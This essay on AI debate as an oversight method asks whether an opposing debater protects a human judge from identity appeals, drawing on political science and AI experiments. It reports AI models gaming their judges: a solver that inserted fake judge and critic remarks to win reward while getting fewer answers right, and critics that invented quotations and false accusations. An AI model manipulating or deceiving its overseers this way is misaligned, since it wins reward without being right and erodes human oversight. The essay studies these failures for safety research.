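Here x is the person's general outlook, positive for progressives and negative for conservatives, and d is how far the two camps disagree on that issue. Because x has opposite signs in the two camps, the same conflict pushes them in opposite directions. The stereotype exaggerates a real difference, so people should move furthest on the issues where the camps already disagree most, and they did. When the economic conflict was salient, each camp moved about 0.16 to 0.20 points more for each extra point of existing disagreement. When the cultural conflict was salient, each camp moved 0.06 to 0.09 points more.

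The formula also explains why a reply in kind could make matters worse. A person may have the economic conflict in mind, the cultural conflict, or neither. If s is the salience of one conflict and t the salience of the other, the share of people who identify with a side in the first conflict is

eˢ/(1 + eˢ + eᵗ).

The salience s measures how much people are thinking about the conflict, whichever side brought it up. Suppose the town–country conflict replaces the economic one, and s and t both start at 0. A third of judges then have the town–country conflict in mind. If the repair debater's jibe raises s by 1, the share rises to 58%, and if the heat-pump debater's reply raises s by another 1, it reaches 79%. The two remarks may sway the average judge equally in opposite directions, but their effects on salience add up.

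This goes beyond what Gennaioli and colleagues tested. Their participants each thought about one conflict, chose their own enemies, and heard no persuaders. The researchers also scored answers by how progressive they were, so we cannot tell even from the factual questions whether people became less accurate. A judge with evidence and a right answer to find might resist identity appeals better. Gennaioli and colleagues suspect that he might not, and argue that accurate information may fail to correct beliefs, or even backfire, while a conflict is salient. They did not test this either, because they gave participants no information. In their formula, evidence is part of b and keeps its full effect, which fits the findings of Tappin and colleagues better than Gennaioli and colleagues' own warning.

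The experiment also shows that the same person can move either way, depending on which conflict comes to mind. Nearly 30% of participants were progressive on one dimension and conservative on the other. When the cultural conflict was salient, people who were culturally progressive but economically conservative gave answers that were about 0.22 standard deviations more progressive overall than those of people with the opposite combination. When the economic conflict was salient, almost all of that difference disappeared. A debater facing a judge with mixed loyalties might therefore gain more by drawing the judge's attention to a different conflict than by answering the opponent's appeal.

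People who expected their camp and its enemy to disagree on fewer than three of the ten issues ended up with more moderate views than comparable people in the control group, and the gap between progressives and conservatives among them was about 39% smaller. Among people who expected more disagreement, the gap was 21% larger than in their comparison group. The heat-pump debater might use this by saying that farmers and newcomers both want warm classrooms and low bills, then returning to the figures. But the researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so people who expect little disagreement may differ in other ways from people who expect a lot. A judge who already sees heat pumps as a city fashion also may not believe a debater who says the two groups agree.

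## Does naming an identity appeal take away its force?

A debater can point out an opponent's identity appeal instead of matching it. The argument that an opposing debater protects the judge depends on this reply, because the judge still learns nothing about the boiler when two appeals cancel out. The closest evidence on whether pointing out an appeal works comes from election campaigns in the United States, where politicians have accused rivals of appealing to white voters' racial attitudes.

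### Why an appeal might work only while nobody notices it

During the 1988 presidential election, George Bush repeatedly told voters about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts. Horton had escaped while on temporary release and attacked a white couple, and Bush blamed his Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, the state's governor. Bush and his aides spoke only about crime, but menacing photographs showed Horton's race. According to Mendelberg (2001), in *The Race Card*, neither the candidates nor the press treated the story as racial for 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks. Then the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called it an appeal to white voters' racial fears. Bush still won, but his ratings fell steeply soon after Jackson's charge, even though most commentators rejected it.

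Mendelberg argues that many white voters have two conflicting attitudes. They resent Black Americans' claims on public resources and believe some negative stereotypes, but they also hold a norm of racial equality, an informal standard that people follow out of conscience or for others' approval rather than from fear of the law. An implicit appeal alludes to race without naming it, so it can stir the resentment without reminding voters of the norm. Once someone names the appeal, voters see that responding to it would violate the norm, and it loses much of its force. An explicit appeal, which uses words such as "blacks" to make a hostile point, should fail from the start for the same reason.

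The Horton case is weak evidence for this. *Countering Implicit Appeals* (Tokeshi and Mendelberg, 2015) points out that news reports began to mention Horton's race at about the time Jackson made his charge, so the change in coverage may have mattered more than the accusation. Mendelberg's experiments are better evidence. In them, a message against welfare made racial attitudes count for more in people's opinions when it came with pictures of Black welfare recipients, but not when the recipients pictured were white.

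If the theory is right, exposure can help by showing voters what a message is really about and by reminding them of the standard it breaks. "Heat pumps are for city folk" refers openly to a group, so the judge of the school debate does not need anyone to decode it. The heat-pump debater has to rely on the reminder, which can work only if the judge holds the standard.

Exposure might also change the form of the appeals without stopping them. Mendelberg describes how American politicians made openly racist appeals while most white voters accepted racial inequality, then turned to allusion as the norm changed. Debaters could make a similar shift in training. If judges punished open jibes about city folk, a remark that heat pumps look like "something out of a glossy magazine" might have the same effect and be harder to recognize as an identity appeal.

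### The dispute over the theory

Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, tested the theory in two randomised experiments with more than 6,300 people. Some participants saw an implicit appeal, an anti-welfare advert showing a Black woman, and others saw an explicit version that also said "especially blacks" took advantage of taxpayers. Participants tended to reject the explicit version, but the implicit one did no more to make racial resentment influence their opinions. Education affected both how readily racial attitudes came to mind and whether people accepted the message. Huber and Lapinski concluded that the theory's assumptions each hold for some people, but not all for the same voter.

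In reply, Mendelberg (2008), in *Racial Priming Revived*, listed 17 experiments, with over 5,000 participants, in which racial cues had affected opinion. She suspected that many of Huber and Lapinski's participants never saw their advert, because at least 62% of participants in an earlier study using the same web television system had not received one. She also objected that Huber and Lapinski had asked about racial attitudes just before showing the adverts, which could have made everyone think about race. Huber and Lapinski (2008), in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, called these concerns unfounded and argued that the experiments supporting the theory had serious flaws.

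Many of the 17 experiments compared a racial cue with no such cue. Those comparisons are good evidence that subtle cues can sway people, but they do not show that recognising a cue stops it from working. Exposing an appeal takes away its force only if recognition has that effect.

Later work suggests that the norm has weakened. Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018), in *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric*, ran four nationally representative experiments and found that racial attitudes had a large, stable influence on opinion whether a message was implicit or explicit. This could mean that both kinds of message work, or that racial attitudes now matter so much that neither adds anything. But the researchers also found that many people recognised hostile racial content and no longer felt angry or disturbed by it. Anspach (2020), in *Trumping the equality norm?*, showed white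 Americans one of three posts by Donald Trump. Compared with a post about the economy, both the implicitly racist post and the explicitly racist one made racially resentful people more likely to describe African Americans using negative stereotypes.

The change is uneven. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood, 2019) used two survey experiments, one before Trump's rise and one after his 2016 victory, and found that the difference between implicit and explicit appeals had disappeared for messages against Black people but persisted for messages against Latinos. Brown University (2019) described an experiment by Wetts and Willer in which implicit appeals still worked as the older theory predicts, and a group of self-described white liberals turned most against welfare after reading one. Whether naming an appeal weakens it may therefore depend on which group the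 appeal targets and who hears it.

In the log-odds model, a weaker norm means a smaller penalty r for an appeal that the judge recognises. If the judge does not mind flattery at all, the flatterer gains no matter how alert its opponent is.

### Six replies to the same attack

Tokeshi and Mendelberg tested replies directly. In their main experiment, in 2013, they had 766 white Americans read a news story about an invented US Senate primary. In the story, a candidate named Peter Moore had released an advert attacking his rival, Governor Michael Wells, for pardoning a former congressman with eight felony convictions, including one for an assault that put a police officer in hospital. The advert showed the governor's photograph beside the convict's mug shot. The researchers varied the race of each man by blending photographs of faces, but kept the text of the story the same.

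Participants rated both candidates, read one of six follow-up stories and then rated the candidates again. In one story, Wells said the advert was trying "to stir up racial fears" and set race against race. In another, he made the same complaint without mentioning race. In a third, he justified the pardon by saying that the trial judge had recommended it and a bipartisan parole board had approved it by five votes to none. A fourth combined this justification with the racial complaint. In the fifth, he changed the subject to the economy. The sixth was an unrelated story about YouTube, so participants who read it saw no reply from Wells.

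The researchers measured how far each reply moved the gap between the two candidates' ratings in Wells's favour. They ran 103 comparisons, so they used a strict threshold for statistical significance. The table shows which replies passed it.

| Wells's reply | Black governor, Black convict | White governor, Black convict | Black governor, white convict | White governor, white convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
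| Calls the advert racial | No clear effect | Helped | No clear effect | Not tried |
| Makes the same complaint without race | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Justifies the pardon | No clear effect | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Justifies it and calls the advert racial | Helped | Helped | Helped | Not tried |
| Changes the subject | No clear effect | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect |
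| Makes no reply | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Calling the advert racial helped the governor only when the governor was white and the convict was Black. This effect did not appear in a preliminary experiment with 670 white participants, where a justification helped in every pairing. The main experiment deserves more weight because the preliminary one used less realistic faces and did not assign the candidates a party. Still, a justification is the more dependable reply.

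The complaint that left out race helped nobody, and it is the closest match to a debater saying only that the opponent is playing on the judge's emotions. To expose an identity appeal effectively, a debater may need to say which loyalty the opponent is using and how.

Naming the appeal may still strengthen a good answer. For a Black governor with a Black convict, combining the racial complaint with a justification clearly worked better than the complaint alone, and probably better than the justification alone. *Rebuttals as deracializing strategies for African American and white candidates* (Tokeshi, 2020) reports a similar pattern from two survey experiments. Criticising the racial nature of an attack restored support for white candidates but not for African American ones, while a justification worked equally well for both, with or without the criticism.

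These results do not show that voters reward the truth. Participants could not check the parole board's vote, and Moore never disputed it, so an invented vote would presumably have worked just as well. An AI debate has an advantage because the opponent can challenge a false justification. The sample also included many young, educated people, who may respond to reasons more than most voters do.

### Who listens to the accusation

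An average effect may not show whose views changed. *The Effectiveness of a Racialized Counterstrategy* (Banks and Hicks, 2019) reports an experiment about the 2016 presidential election. In the experiment, a politician, whose party and race varied, called an implicit racial appeal by Trump racist. Racially conservative whites did not reduce their support for Trump after the accusation, although Mendelberg's theory predicts that they should. Racially liberal whites rated him lower. The result held when Banks and Hicks controlled for partisanship and attentiveness, and they reproduced it in two further studies.

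In this case, exposing the appeal moved people who probably disliked it already, and failed with those it was most likely to attract. An AI debate could have the same problem. In the earlier example, a debater that could identify susceptible judges stopped flattering them once they recognised half of its appeals. But if judges attached to country life do not mind a jibe about city folk even when they recognise it as an appeal, a debater that can identify them has no reason to stop making such jibes.

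Some evidence supports a more hopeful view. Demos' *Exposing racism works better than silence* describes an experiment in which activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota and tested two answers to a candidate's coded racial message. One did not mention race. The other, which did better, named the tactic and said the candidate wanted to divide people to gain power and reward his donors. Demos is an advocacy group whose researchers helped design the test, so this is weaker evidence than Banks and Hicks's three studies. The successful message also did more than expose the appeal, since it attributed a motive to the candidate and invited voters to see themselves as one group that a selfish politician was trying to split.

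### How exposure becomes a second identity appeal

As the message in Minnesota shows, an accusation can itself be an identity appeal. The heat-pump debater could say, "My opponent thinks country people are simple enough to fall for that." This exposes the flattery, but it also appeals to the judge's pride in country people. It might persuade him more than a neutral description of the flattery would, and a debater trained on his verdicts could learn to prefer it. His loyalties would then still decide the verdict, but in favour of heat pumps.

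Naming an identity appeal in neutral terms can have a similar effect if the judge takes it as a sign of whose side the accuser is on. During the 2008 presidential campaign, John McCain's team released an advert that showed Barack Obama with the celebrities Britney Spears and Paris Hilton. Obama said it was meant to scare voters by suggesting he did not look like the presidents on dollar bills. A McCain spokesman then accused Obama of playing the race card. Voters who had not seen the advert as racial now had to decide which campaign had brought race into the election, and many could do so by trusting their own side.

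*The "Racist Card"* (2026) proposes that Republican leaders use this kind of response as a strategy. They question the motives of the people enforcing the norm of equality rather than the norm itself, for example by saying that Democrats call opponents racist for political gain. If this is right, a voter can believe that racism is wrong and still dismiss every accusation of it from the other party. Naming a racist appeal would then fail because the voter distrusts the accuser.

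The accuser's race can also matter. Tokeshi and Mendelberg cite an earlier experiment in which white Americans were more likely to see a white police officer's shooting of a Black man as racist when a white politician called it racist than when a Black politician did. Stout (2019) warned in *Black candidates know they have to be careful in talking about race* that Black candidates who complained of unfair racial treatment would probably lose support. People may distrust accusers who seem to be defending their own group.

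There is less direct evidence that an accusation signals a political side. Tokeshi and Mendelberg asked participants to rate Wells's ideology after he called the advert racial, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). His average rating was 2.83 when he was white, and 2.85 or 3.16 when he was Black, depending on the convict's race. The differences were not significant, so a more liberal image does not seem to explain why the accusation helped a Black governor less. But Wells made the accusation in all these versions, so the comparison cannot show whether making it changed how people saw him. The researchers also put both candidates in the participant's own party (or, for independents, in the same party as each other), which removed the most obvious reason to treat an accusation as partisan.

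If judges penalise identity appeals, debaters also gain by alleging them falsely. The heat-pump debater might, for example, dismiss the point about what farm families would pay as pandering to farmers. Mendelberg's test for racial appeals is to replace the group, rather than delete it, and see whether the message still works as before. The point about cost would still matter if the families who paid most lived in town, but "heat pumps are for country folk" would lose its appeal to the judge if it named another group. Settling such accusations, however, leaves the judge less time to consider the boiler itself.

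### Accusing and answering in the school debate

Suppose the repair debater says that heat pumps are for city folk who have never held a spanner. The heat-pump debater can respond with an accusation, "My opponent is trying to win you over by setting country people against city people." Or it can answer the implied claim that nobody nearby could mend a heat pump by saying, "A fitter in the next village services forty of them, and the engineer who inspected your boiler expects it to last two more winters."

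The judge may welcome the accusation if he believes he should resist flattery, or take it as an insult if he sees nothing wrong with standing up for country people. The accusation also mentions the conflict between town and country again, which could make that conflict more salient, as Gennaioli and colleagues' formula suggests.

The numbers in this example are invented. As before, the evidence already heard favours heat pumps by 1, the judge has no prior lean, and an unanswered jibe moves him 0.5 towards repair. If he accepts the accusation, he instead moves 1 towards heat pumps. If the accusation insults him, the jibe keeps its effect and he moves another 0.5 towards repair. The answer on substance adds 0.75 to the evidence for heat pumps but does not change the jibe's effect.

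| Heat-pump debater's reply | Heat pumps win if the judge would accept the accusation | Heat pumps win if the accusation would insult him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| Accuses | 88% | 50% |
| Answers the substance | 78% | 78% |

A debater that does not know which kind of judge it faces should accuse its opponent only if at least 73% of judges would accept the accusation. Otherwise it should reply with the facts about the fitter and the boiler, which also bear on the judge's decision, whichever way he leans.

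Answering on substance works best with a judge who takes offence, but it protects only one verdict and doesn't teach debaters to stop flattering him. If the repair debater had not made the jibe, the heat-pump debater could still have used its turn for the same facts, and repair would have won 15% of the time. With the jibe, repair wins 22% of the time against an answer on substance, so training continues to reward the jibe. The jibe hurts repair only when the heat-pump debater makes an accusation that the judge accepts, which cuts repair's chance to 12%.

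A debater could try to do both, as Wells did in his combined reply, by saying, "The engineer gave the boiler two more winters, and calling heat pumps a city thing doesn't make it last longer." The facts come first, and a single clause exposes the identity appeal. In Tokeshi and Mendelberg's main experiment, this combination helped in all three pairings where they tried it. But their experiment ended after a single reply, while the repair debater would have another turn and could complain that the heat-pump debater was sneering at country people.

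Researchers can also try to supply the missing norm with a rule, such as Irving and colleagues' instruction to punish misleading behaviour. Most judges would probably like to think of themselves as fair, but they may enforce a rule they are given less willingly than a standard they already feel bound by. Mendelberg traces the norm of racial equality to decades of protest, court rulings and legislation, and no comparable effort has made people ashamed of jokes about city folk.

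### When the accuser is an AI

The accusers in the experiments by Tokeshi and Mendelberg and by Banks and Hicks were human politicians, whose race or party could affect how people responded to the accusation. An AI debater has no race or birthplace, so a judge might find it harder to dismiss its accusation as one group defending itself. The accusation might therefore work better than it does for a politician.

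But the judge can still find a reason to distrust a debater that names an identity appeal. He knows that the debater is trying to win, so he may treat the charge as a tactic. He may also infer which side the debater is on from the answer it defends. An AI that argues for heat pumps could sound to him like a spokesman for the people who buy them. Using the same model for both debaters would not remove this impression, because each would still defend a different answer. If he thinks of AI as a product of big-city companies, that could count against both debaters about equally, but it would weaken an accusation about country people more than a report of how many heat pumps the local fitter services.

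An experiment could separate these effects by giving all judges the same debate and exposure, but telling some that the speaker was an AI and others that it was a person from the town or the country. It would need to record verdicts separately for judges who liked the original appeal and judges who did not. If only the second group changed their verdicts, the AI accuser would have the same limitation as the politicians in Banks and Hicks's experiment.

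## Does an opponent protect the judge of an AI debate from manipulation?

Rhetoric can sway the human judge of an AI debate even while an opponent argues the other side. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the judge would be safer if the opponent pointed out the rhetoric. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who planted rhetorical devices in debates about detective stories and later asked the judges what they had noticed.

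### Debates with rhetoric on one side

Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both retold the facts, made their accusations, and then gave rebuttals. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The guilty guest wore pointed heels, which leave dents in carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets.

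Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used one of four devices, for 68 debates in all. The first device was anchoring, in which the debater treated one fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything that followed. The second was jargon, such as calling a slip in a witness's story "a localized temporal inconsistency". The third was a logical fallacy, such as judging a man's whole character by a single outburst, and the fourth was extra length.

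The 369 judges each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and earned a small bonus for siding with the debater who accused the real culprit. Each side used the devices about equally often, so the side using one should have won about half the time if the devices had no effect. It won 58.6% of the 297 manipulated debates, 8.6 percentage points more than half (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that some devices worked better than others.

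The largest estimate was for extra length, which may not be manipulation. The longer speeches added a reason and the facts behind it, so a judge who moved towards them could have been responding to evidence. The estimates for the other three devices averaged about 8 points.

The devices did not make judges less accurate overall, because they supported the truth as often as they opposed it. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. In the manipulated debates, accuracy works out to roughly 60% when the device favored the debater accusing the real culprit and 43% when it favored the other debater.

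The 51% success rate in the plain debates also means that the right side had almost no advantage to begin with. If the evidence had been strong enough for the right side to win 88% of the time, the same shift in log-odds would have lowered that rate by only about 4 points. Devices like these therefore matter most when the debate leaves the judge close to undecided.

It is also unclear whether the devices helped both speakers. The first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, 67% when it used a device, and 50% when the second speaker used one. Only the second speaker did better with a device than in the plain debates, but the 71% is imprecise because only 72 people judged plain debates. The speaking order also never changed within a story, and four stories are too few to separate the benefit of speaking first from that of having the more convincing case.

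### What happened when judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased debating and which side seemed more biased. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side.

| Judges of manipulated debates | Number | Chose the manipulated side | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the manipulated side | 88 | 48% | 52% |
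| Did not name it | 209 | 63% | 51% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the break-even recognition rate. If 50% is neutral, an unrecognised device gained its user 13.2 points and a recognised one cost 2.3. The break-even point is then

13.2/(13.2 + 2.3) ≈ 85%.

At the actual recognition rate of 30%, the device gains 8.6 points on average. If an opponent doubled that rate to 60%, the gain would fall to about 4 points, and training would still reward the device.

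The break-even point is high because judges barely penalised the devices they recognised. On the log-odds scale, an unrecognised device gained the debater 0.54, close to the 0.5 assumed earlier for the jibe about city folk. A recognised device lost the debater only 0.09, compared with the 1 assumed in that example. If identity appeals worked the same way, a judge who recognised the jibe would mostly ignore it, and the repair debater would lose little by trying it.

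The estimate of 85% is very uncertain because only 88 judges recognised the device. Their true rate of choosing the manipulated side could plausibly be from 37% to 58%. If it were 37%, and the other group's rate were unchanged, a device would stop helping the debater who used it once judges recognised about half of such devices. If it were 58%, the device would help even if every judge recognised it.

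The comparison also doesn't show that recognition changed anyone's verdict. Judges answered the questions about bias after choosing a side, and someone who has just rejected a debater may be more likely to call it biased. Many reports of bias had little to do with the devices, since 49% of people who read a plain debate reported bias, compared with 55% of those who read a manipulated one. If judges' verdicts influenced their reports of bias, recognition may have protected them less than the table suggests, or not at all.

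The judge could also resist a device better if an opponent exposes it than if he only notices it himself. Before the judge decides, the opponent can explain what the device is doing and why the judge should discount it. An open identity appeal, such as the remark about city folk, is probably also easier to spot than anchoring.

The last column of the table shows that judges who identified which side used the device were no more likely to find the culprit. Sometimes the side using it was right, and discounting the device then led judges away from the correct answer. Even if exposure teaches debaters to drop the device, judges also need help with the evidence.

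Some judges looked harder at the evidence, and it seems to have helped. Those who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%, and many of those who missed the heel marks had focused on the colonel's pockets. But attention to physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices. In manipulated debates, these judges still sided with the debater using a device 69% of the time. Judges who had more experience of debates, or who said they were familiar with the device they faced, were not clearly better at resisting it either.

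Keeping only the confident verdicts would not have helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Confidence was a better guide in the debates run by Carro and colleagues, where neither side had instructions to manipulate. Human judges there were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The two experiments used different questions, so manipulation may not explain the difference.

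### What the opponent could not do

Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. But in their debates the other side could respond only to the accusation, not to the rhetoric. They created each manipulated debate by rewriting the speeches of the side using the device and leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. Even the original rebuttals responded to an outline of the rival's argument rather than its actual wording. In the heat-pump example, this would be like having the heat-pump debater read a speech written before the repair debater made its jibe about city folk.

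The experiment also had no consultancy condition, in which a single debater used a device with nobody arguing against it, so we cannot tell whether the opponent reduced the effect of the devices. They might have moved verdicts by 20 points in a consultancy, with the opposing speeches removing more than half of that, or the opponent might have made no difference.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe devices that had already passed a test, and a random piece of jargon might have less effect. The result may still be a reasonable guide to AI debate, because training also selects for whatever wins. Training would probably produce stronger devices, since debaters could try thousands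 of variations on the judge whose verdicts count.

None of the four devices was an identity appeal, and most people have no group identity at stake in a story about a stolen necklace. But one judge, who felt that a story about a missing briefcase offered too little evidence against either of two railway porters, identified unprompted with one of them as a fellow reserved person and admitted to being biased. That judge reached the wrong verdict. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that judges who find the evidence thin may favor the person they resemble.

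Other experiments cover parts of the missing test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the researchers told debaters they would earn points for exposing logical flaws in the opponent's arguments, but gave them no information about the judge to appeal to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), both debaters received instructions to use "persuasive rhetoric" and a description of the judge, an AI model playing a character, so both could have tailored their appeals. The instructions also told them to point out flaws in each other's reasoning, which is different from warning the judge that an opponent is appealing to the judge's loyalties.

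Liu and colleagues' published debates would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could add a sentence naming the device to the opponent's rebuttal and compare verdicts with and without that sentence. If naming the device removed its whole 8.6-point advantage, they would need about 520 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They should also add false accusations to debates that don't use the device, to see whether judges can tell them from true ones.

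### Hearing a case for both answers

An opponent might protect the judge just by giving him another case to consider, even without exposing any manipulation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

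Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. But reading both arguments did make people defer less to the model, moving them about a third less towards its answer on the log-odds scale. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and not clearly less accurate on those it got right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

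People who had read both arguments deferred less to the model, but their probabilities matched the truth less well. The others had mostly trusted the model with high confidence, which helped them because it was right three times out of four. An opposing case is therefore most useful when the first adviser is often wrong, as a debater assigned the wrong answer always is.

The two arguments did not respond to each other, and neither was deliberately manipulative. Any protection they gave came from offering an alternative. This suggests that in the school debate, a plain case for heat pumps might make the repair debater's speech, including its flattery, less persuasive to the judge, even if nobody mentioned the flattery.

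A second study by Recchia and colleagues tested a helper with no side to defend. They gave 106 freelancers an AI model's answers to 48 questions and about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The list did not improve their accuracy. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they treated evidence for part of the answer as evidence for all of it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would have helped a non-expert. A debater who wins by finding the fatal flaw has a stronger incentive to choose useful points, but the study did not test debaters.

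### A critic that made tricks stop working

An experiment on mathematics comes closest to showing that an opponent can eliminate manipulation during training. Kenton and colleagues trained one AI model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. For comparison, they trained a solver with no critic.

The solver without a critic learned to manipulate the judge by using authoritative language and inserting fake remarks from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake remarks. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver earned higher rewards while getting fewer answers right.

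With a critic, the solver did not use these tricks late in training, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic mainly pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. The judge then worked through the solution carefully. Complaining about impersonation was not one of the critic's main strategies.

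This is more encouraging about answering on substance than the earlier school debate example, where a reply about the village fitter left the jibe's effect intact. A good objection may make the judge check the argument, and he may then pay less attention to the trick. In the model, this would reduce k, the gain from an unrecognised appeal, without raising p, the chance that the judge recognises it. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate kept the judge accurate, so this is only one possible explanation.

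*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that an opponent protects the judge. Moving from consultancy to debate reduced errors by 7.4 percentage points with one family of AI judges but only 1.2 with another. The critic's opening changed what the first family's judge checked. The second family's judge treated the critic as another source to defer to, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same.

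The critic can also manipulate the judge. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

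When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, its solutions became nearly as accurate as they had been with the ordinary judge, although its replies also used capital letters and accusations. False claims of flattery could mislead the judge in the school debate in the same way, and they would be harder to disprove than an invented quotation.

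Telling the critic to be fair did not help. In one version, it was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, but it learned the same hostile style as a critic told to attack, because it was rewarded only for winning. A rule that debaters should expose only genuine identity appeals might fail in the same way, unless the judge could tell which accusations were true.

Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge in these experiments could at least try to rework the problem. The resident judging the school debate cannot calculate the building's heat loss, so a good objection gives him less that he can check,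 and he may have to decide which debater to trust.

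## Does competition push rivals to make more identity appeals?

Political scientists have long studied ethnic outbidding, in which politicians compete for a group's votes by each claiming to defend it more fiercely than the others. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle set out the theory in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), and Donald Horowitz developed it in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). Two AI debaters competing for the same judge's vote could escalate in a similar way. Nobody appears to have counted identity appeals while training debaters, but researchers have recorded in several experiments how training affects the use of populist language, emotive attacks and other tricks.

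### How politicians outbid each other

Rabushka and Shepsle begin with a country whose ethnic groups want opposite things, such as different official languages, and care intensely about them. Around independence, moderate leaders from several groups govern together and keep their promises vague, so that every group can hope for a good outcome. Ambitious politicians outside the coalition then tell their own groups that the moderates have betrayed them. The moderates can either lose voters or make tougher promises. Tougher promises alarm the other groups, whose leaders then face the same choice, and the coalition eventually collapses.

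Horowitz explains why moderates cannot make up their losses with voters from the other group. Suppose a country has 60 voters in one group and 40 in another, and nobody votes for the other group's party. If the larger group's party offers a compromise, it gains none of the 40 votes but may lose some of its own 60 to a more extreme rival. That rival is its only serious competition, so the party moves toward the rival's position.

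Sri Lanka is a standard example. Before the 1956 election, the governing United National Party dropped its promise of equal status for the Sinhala and Tamil languages and backed Sinhala alone, because S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike's party was campaigning for that. Bandaranaike still won. When he made a pact with Tamil leaders the next year, the United National Party campaigned against it, and he later abandoned the pact.

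The school debate most resembles competition within a single group, because both debaters want the same countryman's vote. The heat-pump debater says that a real countryman looks after his own, and the repair debater replies that a real countryman would never let a city firm tell him how to heat his school. Each appeal makes the previous one sound half-hearted, so a debater may need a stronger one just to compete. The log-odds model does not include this effect, and appeals spread in it simply because they win.

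But the debaters lack some of what drives outbidding. A politician can adopt a more extreme policy, while a debater has to keep arguing for the answer it started with and can only make its language more extreme. Horowitz's moderates also can never win votes from the other group, whereas a judge open to either answer can vote against whichever debater annoys him.

Chandra (2005), in *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability*, argued that outbidding theory wrongly assumes that each voter has a single fixed identity. A voter in India may be a Hindu, a member of a particular caste and a speaker of Tamil, and a party can appeal to any of these identities. A party that takes a hard line for all Hindus may lose lower-caste Hindus to a party that represents their caste, so it has a reason to appeal beyond its keenest supporters. Chandra concluded from the Indian case that parties can moderate their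 appeals after a period of outbidding when politics has several dimensions of identity, and that institutions that restrict politics to one dimension make democracy less stable.

This is only partly reassuring about AI debate. The countryman judging our debate is also a father, so the heat-pump debater can mention his child instead of competing over who is the truest countryman. But parties moderate because they need votes from many people with different combinations of identities, while a debater needs to persuade only one judge. It can switch between his identities without moderating its appeals, so he may hear just as many appeals on a wider range of subjects.

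Some evidence suggests that politicians respond in kind. *When Do Candidates “Go Negative”?* reports an experiment that varied features of the opponent and the race and recorded when candidates would attack. They were more likely to attack if the opponent had attacked before or if they expected a net gain, but the risk of retaliation made no difference. Attacks are not identity appeals, but if debaters behaved the same way, one debater's identity appeal would make the other's more likely, and the prospect of a reply would not deter the first appeal.

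### Close elections and loyal voters

*Political Competition and Ethnic Identification in Africa* (Eifert, Miguel and Posner, 2010) tested whether elections strengthen ethnic identities. It used 22 surveys from ten African countries between 1999 and 2004, in which 35,505 people were asked what group they belonged to "first and foremost", apart from their nation. About 31% named a tribe or language group, and 36% a class or occupation.

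The researchers compared survey answers within each country at different distances in time from a presidential election. When the election was nearly tied, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to name an ethnic group for each month closer to the election they were surveyed, or nearly 22 points over a year. The effect shrank as the winner's margin grew and disappeared at a margin of about 40 points. Most of the increase in ethnic answers was matched by a decrease in answers naming class or occupation.

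Eifert and colleagues could not tell whether politicians made more ethnic appeals as the vote approached or voters realised without prompting that the winner would favour his own group. If the appeals were responsible, their finding is a reason to worry about self-play, which matches a debater against a copy of itself and so tends to produce close contests. If voters were thinking about who would get the money, the finding matters less, because neither debater will have money to hand out after the verdict. The experiment on attacks also found that the closeness of a race did not affect whether candidates attacked.

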